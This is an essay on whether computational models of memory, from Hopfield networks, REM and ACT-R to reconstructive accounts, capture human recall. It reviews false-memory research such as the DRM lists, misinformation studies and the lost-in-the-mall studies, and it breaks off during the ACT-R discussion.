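# Can Computational Models of Memory Capture Human Recall?

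## What it means to compare recall to running a program

Recall means producing information about a past event, and psychologists have compared it to a computer running a program since the mid-twentieth century. Suppose a woman photographs the menu at a restaurant and saves the photo on her laptop. A month later, a friend asks her about the meal. She opens the file, and the screen shows the menu exactly as the camera captured it. Then she describes the dinner from memory. She correctly says that the fish was overcooked and that someone at the next table broke a glass. She also says, just as confidently, that the waiter brought bread before the starters. He didn't, though waiters in such restaurants usually do.

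The laptop returned what was stored on its disk, while the woman reconstructed the evening from what she retained of it and what she knows about restaurants. This difference could mean that remembering is unlike anything a program does, or only that she is not running the kind of program that opens files. Much of the dispute over computational models of memory is about which of these conclusions the evidence supports.

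### Encoding, storage and retrieval

Psychologists usually divide memory into three stages. The memory entry in MIT Press's Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines encoding as taking information in and giving it a form that can last, storage as keeping it, and retrieval as getting it back. Storage includes consolidation, in which a new memory gradually becomes stable and depends less on the hippocampus, the brain area that first records it. Any stage can fail, according to Noba's textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, which may leave a gap or a false memory. The woman may have added the bread to her memory at the table, where she expected it and paid no attention, or a month later as she spoke.

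When recall fails, it is hard to tell from the outside which stage went wrong. Someone who cannot produce a name today may produce it tomorrow, so a failure to recall does not prove that the information is gone. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) go further in *Key-value memory in the brain*. They see no decisive evidence that the brain ever permanently loses stored information, and they consider retrieval the main limit on memory.

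The memory trace is the lasting change that the dinner made in the woman and that now lets her recall it. The engram is the physical form of that trace. By this definition, the trace may or may not resemble the dinner. Her friend's question is a cue, which is information that starts a retrieval. A smell or one of her own thoughts could also have been a cue. If the friend had instead shown her a picture of a dish and asked whether it had been on the table, that would have been a test of recognition, which requires her to judge an item rather than produce it. A picture of a similar dish that she had never seen would be a lure.

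Her memory of that evening is episodic memory, which is memory for particular events she has lived through. Her knowledge that restaurants serve bread is semantic memory, which is general and not tied to any one event. Psychologists use the term schema for her organised knowledge of how such meals go. The bread she recalls is an intrusion, a remembered detail that was not in the original. She may get the bread wrong and still remember the gist, the general meaning of the evening without its exact details.

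### By address, by content, by rebuilding

A computer normally fetches data by address. In *Memory* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield compared this to a library 100,000 storeys tall with one book on each floor. A reader needs only the floor number to get a book. The number carries no information about the book's contents, and even a slightly wrong number leads to a different book. Hennig's *Learning and Memory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, makes the same point about machines, saying that if one bit of the address is flipped, the memory is lost.

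A content-addressable memory retrieves an item from a part of that item. A telephone number, a face or a shared experience can each bring back everything else one knows about a person, and no single piece serves as the address, as a floor number would. Hopfield compared this kind of memory to a landscape of closed valleys in the rain. A drop that lands anywhere on a slope runs down to the bottom of that valley. The landing point stands for the partial cue and the bottom for the complete memory. In his example, the memory is a string of fourteen ones and zeroes, and the system should correct a cue that has five of them wrong. A drop that lands halfway between two valleys ends up in one or the other, so the system never recalls a mixture of two memories. Hopfield thought this fortunate because the average of two telephone numbers is useless.

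The woman's memory of the bread was a reconstruction. The trace supplied the fish and the glass, the schema supplied the bread, and the account that combined them did not exist until she gave it. Reconstruction can produce something that never existed, whereas a content search that completes a pattern ends at something already in the store.

The line between them is not always sharp. Gershman and colleagues describe memories that keep a key, used for finding, apart from a value, the content to return, much as a book keeps its index apart from its text. The system compares a query with every key and returns a weighted sum of the values,

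v̂ ∝ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ,

where each weight α grows with the match between the query and that key. If one weight dwarfs the others, the output is close to a single stored item. If several dinners match the question about equally well, the output is a blend of them, and it may correspond to no dinner that took place.

Some computer hardware searches memory by content, as brains do. Manea, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* that nobody has found in the brain an addressable memory like a computer's. But they also trace commercial chips that search by content back to the 1970s, and network equipment has long used such chips to look up routes. So the absence of addresses in the brain rules out only one of the kinds of memory that computers use.

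### Three claims in one comparison

People who compare recall to running a program may be making any of three claims. The *copy claim* is that a memory is a stored copy of an experience, which recall reads back. This idea is much older than computers. John Locke called memory a storehouse in 1690. Frederic Bartlett, the British psychologist who made reconstruction a subject of research, rejected the copy claim in 1932. *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) quotes his description of a storehouse as a place where people hope to find things "exactly as they were when first stored away".

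The *procedure claim* is that recall follows definite procedures over stored information. A series of steps leads from the trace, the cue and whatever else the person knows to the answer, and a good enough psychologist could write the steps down. Some steps may involve chance. The stored information need not be complete or accurate, and it can concern more than the event being recalled.

The *computational claim* is that the mind is in some sense a computing system, and its meaning depends on which sense is intended. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes several positions. The classical position is that the mind applies rules to symbols that combine like words in a sentence. The connectionist position is that it resembles a network of simple units whose connections change with learning. Other accounts concern what makes any physical system a computer. One of these requires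 parts whose function is to manipulate physical properties, such as the timing of nerve impulses, step by step according to an algorithm. The loosest reading, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* presents alongside the stricter ones, equates computation with information processing. Colombo reports a worry that loose readings count walls and buckets of water as computers. If they do, calling the mind a computer adds nothing to what anyone already believed.

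One of these claims can be true while another is false. A plaster cast of a footprint is a copy, but no interesting procedure produced it. One could also hold that reasoning is computation but remembering is not. The most important case for recall is when the copy claim is false and the procedure claim is true, and a fault in office machinery is a clear example.

In July 2013 the German researcher David Kriesel found that certain Xerox scanners were changing the numbers on the pages they scanned. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reported that the figure for one room on a building plan had changed from 21.11 to 14.13. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed only because the column should have been in ascending order. Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the errors came from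 the way the machines saved space. The software cut the page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and used one patch from each group to replace the rest. If a 6 was grouped with the 8s, the scan showed a sharp 8 in its place, copied from elsewhere on the page.

This is lossy compression, meaning the machine stores less than the original and can rebuild it only approximately. The copy claim is false of these scanners, but the procedure claim is plainly true of them, and so is the computational claim on any reading. Their mistakes look plausible, as the woman's bread does, because the scanners and the woman both fill a gap with something typical. Kriesel also describes a lossless method that begins with the same sorting into groups but saves the difference between each patch and its representative, so it can recover the original page. Whether such a system returns a copy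 or a plausible substitute therefore depends on how much it stores.

The scanner example shows only that a computation can produce this kind of error. The scanner reuses patches from the same page, whereas the woman drew on a lifetime of meals, and her brain does not work by sorting patches of ink. Still, the example is enough to block a quick inference from an intrusion to the conclusion that recall is not computational. An intrusion counts against the copy claim but does not refute the procedure claim or the computational claim, although some critics argue that errors of this kind are evidence against computation as well.

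### Models and the things they model

A computational model of memory represents what a person retained from an experience, applies rules for retrieving it, and produces predicted responses that an experimenter can compare with real ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on such models describes REM ("retrieving effectively from memory"), which Richard Shiffrin and Mark Steyvers published in 1997. REM models how people recognize words from a list they studied. It represents each word as a row of numbers, one for each feature of the word or of the setting in which the person saw it. Each feature has a probability *u* of being stored in the long-term trace. A stored feature has a probability *c* of being copied correctly, and otherwise a random value replaces it. If a word has twenty content features, *u* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.7, the average trace holds seven correctly copied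 features, three random values and ten blanks.

At test, the model compares the test word with every trace from the list. Each matching feature raises a trace's activation and each mismatch lowers it. If the average activation exceeds one, the model responds that the word is old. Thousands of simulated trials give the proportions of old words it correctly accepts and new words it mistakenly accepts. Models of recall usually add a search in which they sample a trace, favoring more active ones, and try to recover its content. They then answer, sample again or stop. REM's traces are poor copies even when first stored, and its rules are as definite as any program's.

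A model can predict what people do without working the way people do. A computer can calculate the path a raindrop will take, but hardly anyone infers that the raindrop calculates its path. Colombo and Piccinini make the same point about thought in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023). Even if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, can mimic reasoning, it does not follow that people reason the way the machine does. In *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, Piccinini (2007) distinguishes computational modelling, which uses a computation to describe a system's behaviour, from computational explanation, which attributes that behaviour to computations the system itself performs.

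A model can "capture" human recall in a weak sense, by giving the same answers and making the same mistakes as people, or in a stronger sense, by also reaching them through the same steps. Evidence for the weaker sense is much easier to get, because we can directly observe only the answers.

### How much, or how true

Before comparing a model's answers with a person's, a researcher has to decide what makes an answer good. Koriat and Goldsmith distinguish two views. In the storehouse view, memory is a place where people deposit items, and its quality depends on how many they can still retrieve. In the correspondence view, memory is a description of the past, and its quality depends on how well it fits what happened.

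Their example is a witness to a crime at which five people, A to E, were present. If she names only A, B and C, she scores 60 per cent for quantity, because she named three of the five, and 100 per cent for accuracy, because everyone she named was there. If she also names F, who was absent, her quantity score stays at 60 per cent but her accuracy falls to 75 per cent. The correspondence view also allows for degrees of accuracy. If a burglar was 5 feet 8 inches tall, an estimate of 5 feet 10 is better than one of 6 feet, but scoring answers only as right or wrong would hide this difference. The content of what is remembered matters too. A court may care a good deal whether a witness remembers the gun and forgets the hat or the other way round, while a word-list experiment gives one point for either.

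How much people recall correctly and how accurate their reports are can change independently. In one experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith asked people 60 general-knowledge questions, either open-ended or multiple choice, and either required an answer to every question or allowed people to skip. The reward for a correct answer equaled the penalty for a wrong one. Multiple choice raised the number of correct answers. Allowing people to skip raised the share of given answers that were correct, and when people could skip, the format made no difference to accuracy. Later experiments with word lists gave the same pattern. The accuracy of a report therefore depends partly on what a person decides to leave out, and a model that contains only a store and a search has no component that makes that decision.

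Bruce (1996), in *The correspondence metaphor*, doubted that such an abstract idea would help memory research, since the study of everyday memory had prospered without it. Koriat and Goldsmith's reply, *The correspondence metaphor of memory*, maintains that the idea is useful apart from the quarrel between laboratory and everyday research in which they had introduced it. The metaphor has a practical use in comparing recall to running a program. According to Koriat and Goldsmith, most laboratory studies of free recall ignored wrong answers. A model that fits the data from such a study has passed a test of how much people retain, but it may do nothing to explain why the woman remembers bread.

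### Five accounts of recall

The main accounts differ over what a memory trace holds and what happens to it at retrieval. In the oldest computational account, control processes search and read stored records in long-term memory, much as a program reads its data. In a second family of models, the cue activates many incomplete and faulty traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue. Others treat recall as statistical inference, in which the mind combines a compressed trace with a prior, or what it expected before consulting the trace, to form a best estimate of what happened. In generative accounts, a network learns the patterns in past experience well enough to produce new examples, then constructs the remembered scene from a small trace. The last position denies that people store or compute memories at all.

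## What people get right and wrong when they recall

Each of the five accounts has to explain the same findings about human recall. People leave out most of what happened, and they sometimes add things that didn't happen, usually plausible ones. Psychologists broadly agree on this but disagree sharply about how common the additions are. Two teams that coded the same interviews put the rate of false memories at 35 per cent and 4 per cent.

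### A ghost story retold

Bartlett's best-known evidence came from asking people to read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and then recall it repeatedly. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet warriors in canoes, who invite them to join a raid. One of the young men goes along. During the fighting a warrior says that the young man is wounded, but he feels no pain and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone about it. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

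*Memory Distortions*, a set of lecture slides by Van Selst (2013), gives examples of how the retellings changed. People dropped details such as the place name Kalama. They replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones, so that the seal hunt became a fishing trip. They also added details that seemed to follow from the story, such as an arrow that struck the young man. *Toward a Psychology of Memory Accuracy*, a review by Koriat, Goldsmith and Pansky (2000), quotes Bartlett's conclusion that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction or construction".

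Bartlett's evidence was thin by modern standards. He printed sample retellings but no totals or averages, as Roediger and McDermott (1995) point out in *Creating False Memories*, and for decades nobody repeated his result, partly because of the timing of the tests. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, Wheeler and Roediger found that people who took several tests close together recalled more each time, even with the story Bartlett used. People forgot when the gaps between tests were long.

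Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, finally followed Bartlett's procedure closely. They tested people 15 minutes after they read the story, again after a week, and after six months if they could still reach them. Over time, people forgot more of the story and distorted a growing proportion of what they recalled. At the long delays, they also added statements that had no counterpart in the original.

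The proportion of distortion in recall can grow over time in two ways. People may make more errors, or they may make the same number while forgetting more of the accurate material. The new statements at long delays suggest that some errors were late additions. But the second process is important too, and experiments with word lists show it more clearly.

Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett described cases of impressively detailed and accurate recall, and that neither his experiments nor his theory supports the view that memory is always more or less wrong. Later writers have often credited him with that view. He was attacking the idea that remembering is largely an accurate record of the past, and someone can reject that idea and still think that people usually get things right.

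Expectation can affect recall within minutes as well as over months. In 1981 William Brewer and James Treyens left 30 students in an office for 35 seconds, then took them to another room and unexpectedly asked them to recall what the office contained. Nine recalled books, although there were none. According to Van Selst, the students also tended to leave out objects that don't belong in an office, such as a skull. Yet Koriat and colleagues report that people often remember information that contradicts a schema better than information that fits it. A model that shifted every memory towards the typical case would not reproduce this effect.

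### Words that were never on the list

In 1959, James Deese showed that people's recall of even simple word lists can be quite distorted. Bartlett had avoided nonsense material because he thought it encouraged rote repetition, and later researchers mostly assumed that people would also recall word lists without much distortion. Deese's experiment was largely forgotten until Roediger and McDermott revived it, and psychologists now call the method the Deese–Roediger–McDermott, or DRM, procedure.

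The experimenter picks a word, such as *sleep*, and collects the words people most often associate with it, such as *bed*, *tired* and *dream*. Participants hear the associates but never the word itself, which is called the lure. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of twelve words each and wrote down what they remembered after each list, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65 per cent of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the lure on 40 per cent of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list. They wrote down some other wrong word on only 14 per cent of the lists, so they were not guessing wildly. When the lure appeared, it was in the last fifth of a student's answers 63 per cent of the time.

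The students then took a recognition test. They accepted 86 per cent of the words they had heard and 84 per cent of the lures, but only 2 per cent of unrelated new words. They were sure they had heard the lure 58 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for real list words.

The second experiment used lists of fifteen words, and false recall rose to 55 per cent. Whenever the students accepted a word in the later recognition test, they had to say whether they remembered hearing it, perhaps with some detail of the speaker's voice, or just knew that it had been on a list. For lists they had already recalled, they claimed to remember hearing 72 per cent of the lures they accepted, the same percentage as for accepted words they really had heard.

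These rates do not measure how often people misremember words in general, because Roediger and McDermott built the first experiment almost entirely from the lists that had misled Deese's participants most often. Other lists in Deese's set rarely produced false recall, and one built around *butterfly* never did. Deese explained the difference by asking a separate group what each list word brought to mind and calculating how often the answer was the lure. This frequency had a correlation of 0.87 with the rate of false recall. The correlation is more useful to modellers than the 40 per cent rate, because it can be used to predict which lists will mislead people.

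It is less clear when the lure enters memory. Benton Underwood suggested in 1965 that a person who hears a word may think of a related one and later mistake that thought for something heard. If so, a student who recalls *sleep* is remembering a real thought and is wrong only about where it came from. Roediger and McDermott considered this possible because so many students claimed to remember hearing the lure, but they also allowed that the word might become active in memory without the student noticing. In either case the lure is in memory before the test, so a false recall does not by itself show that the person constructed the word at retrieval.

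Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna proposed another explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, in which people form separate traces of the exact words and of the gist, and the gist lasts longer. *Sleep* fits the gist of its list, which would explain why false recall of it lasts so well. In experiments reviewed by Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011), correct recall fell after two days while false recall tended to rise, and false recall remained high over three weeks. They add that when people study a list once and take several tests, correct recall tends to stay level but false recall tends to increase.

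*Bartlett revisited* applies Bartlett's method to these lists, comparing people who recall a list repeatedly with chains of people who each learn the list from the previous person's recall. Recall of the lures held steady in both conditions. In the chains, more of the real words disappeared at each link, so the lures made up a growing proportion of what remained. Reports can therefore become less accurate without anyone making more mistakes.

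Other changes to the procedure affect true and false recall differently. Adding more associates to a list makes people more likely to recall the lure and less likely to recall any given list word. Adding unrelated words reduces correct recall but doesn't change false recall. Showing a picture with each word reduces false recognition, presumably because it gives people something specific to remember. Warning people about the illusion also reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

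### Misleading questions and other people's accounts

In the DRM procedure, the lure comes from the participant's own associations, but an experimenter can also supply the error. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. Other versions of the question replaced "hit" with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted", and people gave higher estimates when they read "smashed" than when they read the milder verbs.

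A week later, the researchers asked whether people had seen any broken glass in the film, which had shown none. According to Van Selst, 16 of the 50 people who had heard "smashed" said yes, as did 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 in a control group. Changing one verb had more than doubled the errors, though 34 of the 50 people in the "smashed" group still answered correctly. Some people also reported glass at the car crash without hearing either verb, as the control group did.

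The question in this experiment mentioned glass, so participants didn't have to recall it unprompted. A person who remembered a violent crash but nothing about glass could have inferred during the test that there was probably some. Their answer would look the same as one based on a memory that the verb had altered a week earlier. Koriat and colleagues describe a heated debate over whether later information changes the memory itself or only the inferences people make at the test.

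Free recall is a harder test of misinformation because people have to come up with the false detail themselves. For *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used free recall and scanned the brains of 43 people who watched eight events, such as a theft and a scam, each told in 50 pictures. The researchers varied a detail in twelve pictures per event. For example, some people saw a man hide behind a lamp post, and others saw him behind a tree trunk. The participants described the events aloud, then read false details in accounts they believed came from other witnesses. A few hours after their first attempt, they described the original events again.

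Each person saw 96 of these details. People gave the correct detail both times in about 17 per cent of cases, or about 16 details per person. In about 7 per cent, or six or seven details, they gave a planted false detail that they had read and had not mentioned before. The researchers also counted wrong details that came from neither the pictures nor the misleading accounts. The planted details came up less often than these other errors before people read the accounts and more often afterwards, a reversal that ordinary guessing would not produce.

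Brain scans suggest that the false memories began to form while people were reading the misinformation, before the final recall. Shao and colleagues found that people who later recalled the same planted detail had shown similar patterns of activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, while reading it. They found no such similarity when these people recalled the detail, but this is weaker evidence because a larger study might detect one. The researchers note that describing the events beforehand may have changed how people took in the misinformation.

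People who report a planted detail have, in a sense, remembered correctly, since they did read it, but they mistakenly attribute it to the pictures. Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, who study how people identify the sources of their memories, argued that virtually all distortions other than omissions involve mistakes of this kind. A model whose traces contain only the content of an event, and not where that content came from, cannot attribute it to a source, correctly or incorrectly.

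### Lost in the shopping centre

Misinformation of this kind changes a detail of something people saw. In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to produce a memory of an entire event that never happened. They gave 24 adults four stories about their childhood, supposedly from a relative. Three were true, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. Six of the adults reported some memory of the invented event.

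In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland. An older relative of each participant supplied the true events and confirmed that the participant had never been lost in a shopping centre. The team excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought it might have happened. Participants first wrote down what they remembered of each story. Interviewers then questioned them twice, one to two weeks apart, and encouraged them to think harder because more might come back.

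Coders classed each account as a full memory, a partial memory or no memory. A partial memory needed some element of remembering, however minor, and speculation alone did not count. Counting full and partial memories together, 15 per cent of participants had a false memory at the writing stage, 19 per cent at the first interview and 35 per cent at the second. The last figure consists of 10 full memories and 33 partial ones. The repeated interviews also brought out more true memories, with the proportion of true events that people recalled rising from 75 to 87 per cent over the same period.

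The participants' own judgments were more cautious. Before they learned about the deception, 14 per cent said they remembered getting lost, and another 52 per cent said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. When the interviewers revealed that one story was false and asked which, 85 per cent chose correctly. Anyone asked to find the fake would naturally choose the story they remembered least well, so this result does not prove that the remaining false memories were shallow. But even the participants whom the coders credited with a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for their true memories.

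Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the transcripts in 2024. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) describes how they divided the invented story into six core details and counted how many each person explicitly recalled. People with a supposed false memory averaged 1.47. According to the abstract that Tombs reproduces in *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, 20 per cent of those with full false memories and 58 per cent of those with partial ones did not recall being lost at all. About half of both groups also described a similar experience that may have been real, such as getting lost in a different shop. After Andrews and Brewin excluded people with such experiences, required a minimum number of core details and took account of what participants themselves said, 4 per cent remained.

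The same 123 people therefore yield very different rates, depending on what counts as a false memory:

| Criterion | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Said that they remembered the event or believed it had happened | 66% |
| Coders found a full or partial memory | 35% |
| As above, without three people who may have recalled a real event | 33% |
| Said that they remembered the event | 14% |
| Coders found a full memory | 8% |
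| Met the combined criteria of Andrews and Brewin | 4% |

The coders often disagreed. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Psychologists generally want at least 0.7 or 0.8. Szojka and colleagues point out that kappa was as low as 0.60 in the Irish study and 0.49 in the reanalysis, so the figures from both are uncertain.

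Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, object to the 4 per cent figure. They argue that if people reconstruct the past, a false memory should contain pieces of real memories, general knowledge and some speculation. Someone who got lost in one shop but remembers it happening in another has a false memory of getting lost in the second. Excluding that person removes a clear example of the process the experiment was meant to study.

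I think this objection succeeds as far as theories of recall are concerned.

If recall is reconstructive, memories should mix real fragments with suggested ones, and both sides found such mixtures in the transcripts. Andrews and Brewin have a stronger case on how easily suggestion creates a whole event from nothing. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* reports their finding that none of the supposed false memories was entirely false. In their reply, Wade and colleagues describe the 35 per cent as having "false beliefs or memories", although Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) had argued that researchers should report the two separately.

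### Ordinary events, freely told

All these experiments were designed to produce errors. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, measured how often errors occur when nobody tries to cause them. They studied two groups at a hospital in Ontario, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Past Imperfect*. Thirty-four people had gone through a standard procedure for fitting a protective mask, and 40 others had taken an audio-guided tour of a small art exhibition. Days to years later, the participants described the experience in as much detail as they could, with only general prompts, such as whether they could add anything else. The researchers then checked every detail they could verify.

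Between 93 and 95 per cent of those details were correct, and no participant scored below 70 per cent. Accuracy did not fall with age or delay, though the amount recalled did. Younger people on the tour gave an average of 79 details and older people 52, while the mask group, most of whom spoke years after the event, gave 23. Even the best performance covered only about a quarter of the experience, according to Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable Fidelity as We Age*. About 400 academics, including memory researchers, had estimated accuracy at around 40 per cent at best.

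In TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?*, Diamond reports that 76 per cent of participants made at least one error. He stresses that the study involved no misinformation, leading questions or easily confused events. Participants could also leave out anything they were unsure of, which Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments had shown improves accuracy considerably.

Recall of everyday life looks much worse without these advantages. In a 2021 study that the Association for Psychological Science also describes, Elizabeth Laliberte and colleagues tracked 51 adults by GPS and asked them a week later where they had been at particular times. Participants chose the wrong place 36 per cent of the time, although one of the four options was always correct and nobody had misled them. People easily confuse one weekday with another, and a multiple-choice question leads them to answer even when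 they would otherwise have said nothing.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the apparent conflict between an accuracy of 93 per cent and people recalling a DRM lure, a related word that was never presented, on 40 per cent of lists comes from whether the score measures quantity or accuracy. Quantity is the share of the original material that people recall, and accuracy is the share of what they recall that is correct. The same distinction applies to Koriat and Goldsmith's witness.

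Roediger and McDermott's first experiment can be scored both ways. On an average list, a student recalled 65 per cent of twelve words, or 7.8 words. The student also produced the lure 0.4 times and some other wrong word about 0.14 times. That makes roughly 8.3 words, of which 7.8 were correct:

7.8 / (7.8 + 0.4 + 0.14) ≈ 0.93.

In one of the best-known demonstrations of false memory, people's reports are about 93 per cent accurate, close to the figure for the hospital tour. The 40 per cent figure is also correct, but it measures how often people make one particular error that the list was designed to produce.

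Suggestion can raise error rates much further. In the shopping-centre experiments, as Szojka and colleagues explain, researchers supply a complete story, attribute it to a trusted relative, place it among true stories and ask about it repeatedly. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter used similar methods, along with social pressure, in a 2015 study of 60 people, and reported that 70 per cent came to believe they had committed a theft or an assault in their early teens. The choice of event also matters. In 1999, Kathy Pezdek and Danelle Hodge falsely suggested to children that they had once been lost in a mall and had once received an enema. Most children remembered neither event, but those who did were far more likely to remember getting lost.

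Reconstruction and unreliability are therefore different properties. Suppose the waiter in the restaurant really had brought bread, but the woman had paid no attention to it. She would have filled the gap from her schema in the same way, and her memory would have been correct. Expectations are usually a good guide because typical things usually happen. People can therefore reconstruct much of what they remember and still be highly accurate in ordinary life, so the hospital study gives no reason to return to the copy claim. A system can also be unreliable without reconstructing anything, as in Hopfield's library, where a slightly wrong floor number leads to the wrong book.

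How much people reconstruct also seems to vary. In a 1995 experiment by Edward Hirt and colleagues, people who studied material to understand it or form an impression later recalled it with a strong bias towards what they expected. People who studied it to repeat it word for word did not show this strong bias, and the difference between the groups grew with delay. Koriat and colleagues take this as support for the view that people rely more on inference when the memory itself is weak.

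### What a model has to reproduce

It is easy to build a model that makes mistakes. A model of human recall has to make the right ones, at something like the right rates, and otherwise be accurate. The evidence gives it five patterns to match:

- People omit far more than they invent. Even the best recall of the hospital tour left out about three-quarters of it, and people recall less as time passes.
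- Recall drifts towards what people expect, as when a seal hunt becomes a fishing trip. Details that clash with expectation can nevertheless survive especially well.
- Intrusions are closely related to the original material. People produce a DRM lure on 40 to 55 per cent of lists but seldom produce other wrong words, and the strength of the associations predicts which lists will mislead them.
- Errors can take up a growing share of a report as time passes. With DRM lists this happens largely because correct words fade while the lures persist, but Bergman and Roediger's participants also added new material at long delays.
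- When people describe a distinctive event freely, without misleading information, more than nine in ten of the details that others can check are correct, even years later.

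## The case for recall as a program reading stored records

In the oldest computational account of recall, a program searches long-term memory and reads the records it finds. A record need not be a copy of an experience. It holds whatever the person encoded, which may be sparse or mistaken, and the program may read the wrong record, or find none and fall back on general knowledge. The five patterns are therefore less of a problem for this account than they seem, even though a program that reads a file normally returns the file. In its strongest form, the account drops the copy claim and makes the procedure claim unusually specific: long-term memory contains separate records, each record keeps its content until it is needed, and definite steps determine what the person looks for, what they accept and when they give up.

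### The programmer at the console

The comparison with a program goes back to the early texts of cognitive psychology. In *Human Memory*, Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968) divided memory into a fixed structure and control processes that people choose to suit the task, such as repeating a telephone number under one's breath or going through the alphabet to find a name. They compared memory to a computer with a programmer at a remote console. The hardware and any built-in programs that the programmer cannot alter correspond to the structure of memory, and the instructions that the programmer writes correspond to the control processes. Loftus and Schooler (1985) describe a version in which learned mental processes are like software and wired-in ones are like hardware.

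Atkinson and Shiffrin divide the structure of memory into a sensory register, a short-term store and a long-term store. The sensory register keeps a visual image for a few hundred milliseconds. The short-term store keeps a little information for up to about 30 seconds, or longer if the person rehearses it. The long-term store is more or less permanent, though later material can alter its contents or make them hard to find. Transferring information to another store copies it, as in a computer, so the original stays in place until it decays.

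What reaches the long-term store depends on what the person does with the material. In an experiment that Atkinson and Shiffrin cite, Montague, Adams and Kiess gave people pairs of nonsense syllables and had them write down any word or phrase that came to mind as a link. When people still remembered the link they had made a day earlier, they gave the right syllable 70 per cent of the time. When they had forgotten it or changed it substantially, they almost never did.

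Control processes matter just as much at retrieval. Atkinson and Shiffrin describe a graduate student who tried for a long time to name the capital of Washington state and gave up. Later he named Salem as the capital of Oregon and immediately added that Washington's was Olympia, because he had learned the two together. The record was already stored, but he had searched the wrong part of memory. Atkinson and Shiffrin also saw people recall words from an earlier list that they had missed when tested on that list. An experimenter would score such a word as an intrusion, even though it came from a stored record.

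Norma Graham, at Stanford, tried to observe how people search their memory. She asked them for state capitals and, if they failed within five seconds, gave them 30 more seconds and a set of 1, 2, 4, 12 or 24 consecutive letters that included the first letter of the answer. Larger sets led to fewer correct answers. But the average time people took to answer correctly rose as the set grew from one letter to four, then fell for sets of 12 and 24. Atkinson and Shiffrin suggested that people with a short set tried each letter in turn, while people with a long one abandoned this method and searched as they would have done without a hint. Switching between methods in this way would be very like choosing a program. The evidence for a switch is indirect, however, because Atkinson and Shiffrin proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the averages cover only correct answers given in time.

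In Atkinson and Shiffrin's account, a successful search may recover only part of a trace. The person then has to guess the rest or search again for a known answer that fits the part they found. Their account of stored records therefore already allowed for reconstruction.

### Neisser's bone chips

Ulric Neisser gave reconstruction a much larger role. In *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), he compared the psychologist's task to working out how someone had programmed a computer, but he rejected the idea that recall brings back stored copies. Taber's *Excavating a cognitive dinosaur* quotes his comparison of remembering to palaeontology: "out of a few stored bone chips, we remember a dinosaur". In Neisser's view, people store traces of their earlier acts of perceiving and thinking, and recall uses these traces as information for building something new, which need not contain the traces themselves.

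Neisser credited the dinosaur image to Donald Hebb, but Hebb had written about reconstructing early man from a tooth and a rib. Taber suspects that Neisser remembered the general idea and filled in the dinosaur himself.

If recall is a construction, something has to do the constructing. Neisser asked whether this was a little man in the head, working like a palaeontologist from bone chips. That would explain nothing, since the little man would need a memory of his own. The analogy with computer programs helped Neisser explain how a mind could reconstruct the past without a little man. One routine can call others and use their results without any understanding, and the top routine needs no other routine to control it. Evidence against stored copies does not weaken this use of the analogy, because reconstruction still requires stored fragments and a procedure to find and use them.

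### Retrieval as a step in a program

Atkinson and Shiffrin acknowledged that their framework left many choices open, so each experiment needed its own model. ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, is an attempt to use one set of mechanisms for many tasks. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it as software in which researchers can write programs that perform tasks as a person would.

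ACT-R keeps facts and procedures separate. Facts are small records with labelled slots, called chunks. Procedures are rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that", and only one rule acts at a time. A rule can request a retrieval by describing some of the content it needs, without giving an address. The memory module then returns one chunk or signals a failure, and another rule responds to the result. Retrieval is therefore literally a step that a program calls.

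Which chunk comes back depends on activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the person has used it. The base-level activation of a chunk is

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d),

where each t is the time since one occasion on which the person met or retrieved the fact, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers usually set at 0.5. Other terms can raise or lower this figure to give the total activation, A. For example, a chunk related to what the person is currently thinking about gets a boost. The probability of retrieving the chunk is then

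P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s)).

Here τ is a threshold and s is the amount of random noise in activation. A chunk exactly at the threshold has an even chance of retrieval.

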